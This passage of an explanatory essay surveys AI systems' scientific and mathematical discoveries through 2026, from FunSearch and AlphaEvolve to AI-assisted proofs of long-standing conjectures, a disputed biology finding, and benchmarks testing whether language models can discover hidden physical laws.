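How much training adds also depends on how many attempts count as a fair trial. A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so in principle the base model could write any solution the trained model writes. But if it would write a particular proof once in a trillion attempts, nobody will get that proof by sampling. Training that raised the chance to one in 100 would give people a proof they could not otherwise have had. A test with 256 attempts could not distinguish a base model whose chance was one in a trillion from one whose chance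 was zero.

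## What AI systems have discovered and failed to discover

Several AI systems now pair a language model with an automatic test of its output. In 2026, such systems solved famous problems in mathematics, but their record in the natural sciences is much weaker.

### Language models that propose programs

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, evolves short computer programs, with a language model in the place of mutation. It repeats four steps:

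1. It takes a few high-scoring programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new program meant to improve on them.
3. An evaluator runs the new program, scores the output and discards programs that don't work.
4. The system adds the working programs to the database with their scores.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. On a three-by-three grid where lines may wrap around the edges, the largest set with no three points in a line has four points. The eight-dimensional version has 3^8 = 6,561 points, and the largest known set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch searched over programs that ranked the points. A fixed routine then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line, so the evaluator only had to count the points in the finished set.

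AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice.

Both systems are searches in the full sense, with a proposer, an evaluator and a memory. The changes the language model proposes are far from blind, because it has learned from human code what a sensible change looks like. The evaluator supplies what Sutton says a purely imitative model lacks. In Boden's terms, the results are explorations, because people chose both the problem and how to score solutions.

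### The mathematics of 2026

In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), the mathematician Christina Pagel uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. She finds about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when two equilateral triangles share a side. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians had expected this to be true.

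On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so roughly one in eleven yielded a solution or progress. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Pagel, just under half of the results came with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians have to evaluate the rest, and they cannot read hundreds of difficult papers as quickly as a model can write them.

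The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to X differs from its expected value by at most roughly √X. On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. They released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 17 million lines containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's own checker and four independent ones accepted the proof, and other tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the standard statement of the hypothesis.

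The proof required both people and a model. Pagel compares the process to a research team in which some AI agents try to prove smaller claims, others supervise them and abandon dead ends, and a mathematician frames the question and steers the work. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so one company's result became a stepping stone for another's.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the five-page paper gives a counterexample. An internal model found the argument,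 Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

A proof checker establishes that a theorem is true, but not whether the proof contains a new idea. We depend on people who have studied the arguments to judge that.

Alpöge has given the most detailed account. His proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution of an equation is a zero of that polynomial repeated five times, the equation has at most 100/5 = 20 solutions. More repetition gives a tighter limit, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

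Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how they got past this. Alpöge was already combining two ideas from a simplified problem, and he found the right setting to try them in. This led the pair to imitate repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", an existing technique for carrying functions from one symmetrical setting to another. Claude then proposed that for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain should be √X long, or about 1,000 links for X = 1,000,000. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

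By this account, the central idea combines known techniques in a way nobody had tried, and the credit is shared. Maier attributes the whole device of the chain to Claude, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Claude contributed only the chain's length. Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments. He is describing his own result and his employer's model, but he admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

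Nobody else has either. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where they are. Sutton worried that a model's good ideas would vanish because nothing recognised them. Lean has preserved every step of this proof, but somebody still has to find the useful ideas among the lemmas. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, which would be a second round of selection, this time for what people can understand.

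Opinions of the Erdős result are easier to assess because people have read the argument. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers it a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan says the model did not find the answer by brute force and introduced some small new abstractions, though it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

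The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) describes a talk in which Tao divided problem solving into stages. He thought AI was already good at providing and verifying proofs, and said that large models also often produce crucial ideas. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". People chose the Erdős conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis as problems long before any model worked on them.

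### A disputed discovery in molecular biology

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. There, Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses that human scientists test by experiment. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

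Some biologists objected. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

The history of CRISPR supports the biologists' point about difficulty. Researchers noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but it took about twenty years to show what the repeats do and another five to turn the system into a tool. The repeats were still a real finding in 1987. If the new pattern is absent from earlier work, it is also a new observation, though nobody yet knows how important it is.

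People also disagree about who made the discovery. According to MIT Technology Review, AI companies present their systems as discoverers, while others see them as tools like the microscope and say that knowledge comes from collaboration. Scientists have long divided credit between those who propose an idea and those who test it, as histories of astronomy do with Le Verrier, who predicted Neptune's position, and Galle, who observed it. In Anthropic's laboratory, agents did more than a microscope does, because they chose which pattern to report. But if discovery includes evaluation, as Sutton's argument requires, the agents carried out only part of the process.

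### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a stricter test in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This "Einstein test" would distinguish discovery from memory, because the training data would not contain the answer.

The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on texts from before 1900. Zhang reports that Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to the model. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics.

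Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity, and the model still failed. That hint supplies much of the creative step the test is meant to detect, so the failure is probably stronger evidence that this model was weak than that language models in general can't take such a step.

Talkie, a language model trained on English texts from before 1931, has 13 billion adjustable weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) called it the largest model of its kind they knew of. They were still working towards one as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Poor transcription also limits these models. In their experiments, models trained on old books transcribed by standard software achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the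 same amount of computing.

Levine and colleagues want to test whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation. Their early results are in programming, which did not exist in 1930. After seeing some examples in Python, the models can write a few correct programs. In the best case, talkie made a small but real generalisation. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

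Data from after the cutoff also leaked into the training set. Talkie can describe the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, because some documents have wrong dates or introductions that were added later. It would therefore be hard to trust a success on the Einstein test without searching the training data. A failure is currently just as hard to interpret, because every model that could plausibly pass was trained on text about relativity.

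### Predicting without explaining

Testing AI systems on invented physics avoids the problem of leaked answers. Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and it learned to predict their orbits well. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is the same everywhere. When the researchers examined the force law the model had learned, they found a different, incorrect law for each set of planets.

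BACON did better with six planets because its rules could only build short formulas from the quantities it was given. The orbital model could represent almost any pattern, and its training rewarded only accurate prediction, so nothing favoured one simple law over many complicated ones. The model fitted patterns without explaining them, but it was not set up to propose a law and test it, so the result does not show what a system that runs experiments could do.

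*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can discover the laws of 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that change direction over time. The models could release particles, watch how they moved and fit candidate laws to the data. To pass, a model had to predict new motions accurately and explain the law in words. Another language model marked the explanation against a rubric written by experts.

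The best of the 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle, the type of problem Le Verrier solved when he predicted Neptune. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra experiments.

Unlike Wiemann and colleagues, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell their models to look for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, they put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law. In one, a force drove the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object briefly switched the force off. To be credited with a discovery, a model had to give the correct law, including the conditions under which it applied,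 and support it with experiments.

GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent). The other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law as often as GPT-6-Astra made discoveries, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. Gemini 3.7 Flash's observations showed the red ball starting to move unexpectedly, but the model continued with the tests it had already planned. In a room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36 per cent of all the reports for claiming strange laws that weren't there or giving unsupported explanations.

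GPT-6-Astra's better runs look like ordinary good science. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back at the next collision. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. The model collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, which left swapping as the explanation.

| Conditions for GPT-6-Astra | Runs with a discovery |
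|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% |
| Told that laws may be altered, and given a clue | 28.6% |
| Unable to build its own instruments | 4.8% |

Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions still open. Under the strict standard, one report did not count because it showed only that the red balls tested attracted each other, not how the force depended on distance. The percentages therefore understate how often the models noticed something real.

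### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that failures of this kind have a common cause. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, takes the title from a diagram in which Einstein drew a jump from experience to the axioms of a theory. The argument separates three kinds of inference. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. It then runs as follows:

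1. General relativity could not have come from induction, because almost no data counted against Newton. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers blamed Mercury's odd orbit on the planet Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.
2. It could not have come from deduction alone, because it needed new premises. One was the equivalence principle, which holds that the effects of gravity and of acceleration cannot be told apart locally.
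3. Einstein reached this principle by imagining physical experience. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and dropped objects in an accelerating box in space seem to fall to the floor together.
4. Language models handle text without any such experience, so they are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

Zahavy concludes that an AI scientist would need a "world model", a simulation in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

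The first step is the best supported, but it leaves out errors that appear as contradictions between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, so physicists had a contradiction to resolve even without new data. Zahavy accepts that a modern system could find such a contradiction in the literature, and that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. So the dispute is mainly about where the assumptions come from.

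The fourth step is weaker because it moves from how Einstein found the principle to how anyone must find it. In a box that accelerates at a rate A, every object seems to feel a force of m·A, where m is its mass. Gravity near the ground exerts a force of m·g, where g is the same for every object. Both forces are proportional to mass, and physicists had written down both formulas long before 1907. Someone working only with the symbols could have compared the formulas and guessed that they describe the same thing. Nobody has shown that a language model would make that guess, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

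Zahavy names the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the hidden rule, which Zahavy says takes an abductive leap because there are too few examples for statistics. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. GPT-6-Astra's seven discoveries in the simulated room began with surprising events and explanations for them. Language models can therefore make some abductive inferences.

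Zahavy can reply that these were small jumps. The altered laws in the room used familiar concepts such as force and colour, and the grid puzzles lack the physical simulation that he thinks Einstein relied on. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the theta lifts in the Riemann proof do not refute it, though he expects mathematics to need jumps of its own. Pagel reports that on 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity developed over months of work with GPT-6 Astra. It would be a strong counterexample to Zahavy's proposal if experiments confirmed it and the model had supplied a central principle, but neither is known yet.

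No language model has yet produced a new physical principle comparable to Einstein's, but the evidence does not show that the structure of these models makes them incapable of doing so.

### Kinds of thinking or costs of testing

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Discovery Models* that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, programming and games, where a solution may be hard to find but is comparatively easy to check. In much of science, a single check can take an expensive simulation or a laboratory experiment.

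At one second per test, a computer can try a million programs in under twelve days. If one in 1,000 suggestions works, a laboratory that can run 200 experiments has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. If it could first filter the suggestions so that one in 50 worked, its chance would rise to 98 per cent.

Yu and colleagues build such a filter. A language model proposes candidates, and a statistical model trained on earlier results predicts how well each will do and with what uncertainty. Suppose it predicts 0.7 for one molecule, give or take 0.05, and 0.6 for another, give or take 0.3. A common rule adds the prediction and its uncertainty, which favours the second molecule (0.9 against 0.75) because it could turn out much better. After 200 evaluations in an antibody design task, their system reached a binding energy 18.2 per cent lower, and therefore better, than that of a language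 model working alone.

The difficulty of testing explains much of the record, but it fits the simulated rooms poorly. Experiments there were very easy to run, and 11 of 12 models still discovered nothing. Those models had no score to show whether they were improving. FunSearch received one after every attempt, whereas a model in the room received only the positions of some balls.

| Task | Cost of one test | What the system learned from it | Result |
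|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | Very low | The size of the set | A larger set than any known |
| Riemann hypothesis | Low | Whether each step of the proof was valid | A proof |
| Unfamiliar physics, told to find the law | Low | How well a candidate law fitted the data | Best models passed about half |
| Unfamiliar physics, free exploration | Low | How objects moved | Best model succeeded in 16.7% of runs |
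| DNA repeats | High | Little until people ran experiments | A pattern of disputed importance |

The results get worse down the table as the feedback gives less indication of whether the system is on the right track. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many other ways. But the clue that raised GPT-6-Astra's rate from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent revealed that there was something to find and roughly where to look, without reducing the resources needed for any experiment.

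These systems look weakest at choosing what to investigate. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reviewers judged a language model's research proposals to be more novel than those of human experts. The proposals were also less feasible and less varied, and the models were unreliable at evaluating their own ideas. Novel proposals take little effort to write, but nobody has a quick way to test whether one is worth pursuing, and finding out can take a laboratory years.

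A model may be poor at noticing anomalies because its design prevents it, as Zahavy's argument suggests, or because it has had little practice with feedback. These explanations are hard to separate because developers train models with rewards mainly on tasks that a computer can score. Simulated worlds could help to separate them. Developers know the hidden law in each one, so they could reward a model for finding it and then test the model in worlds with quite different laws. If this training made it much better there, the lack of feedback would have been a large part of the problem. Yu and colleagues concede that their approach does not cover discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the objective or the test, and Collins would put most frontier science in that group.
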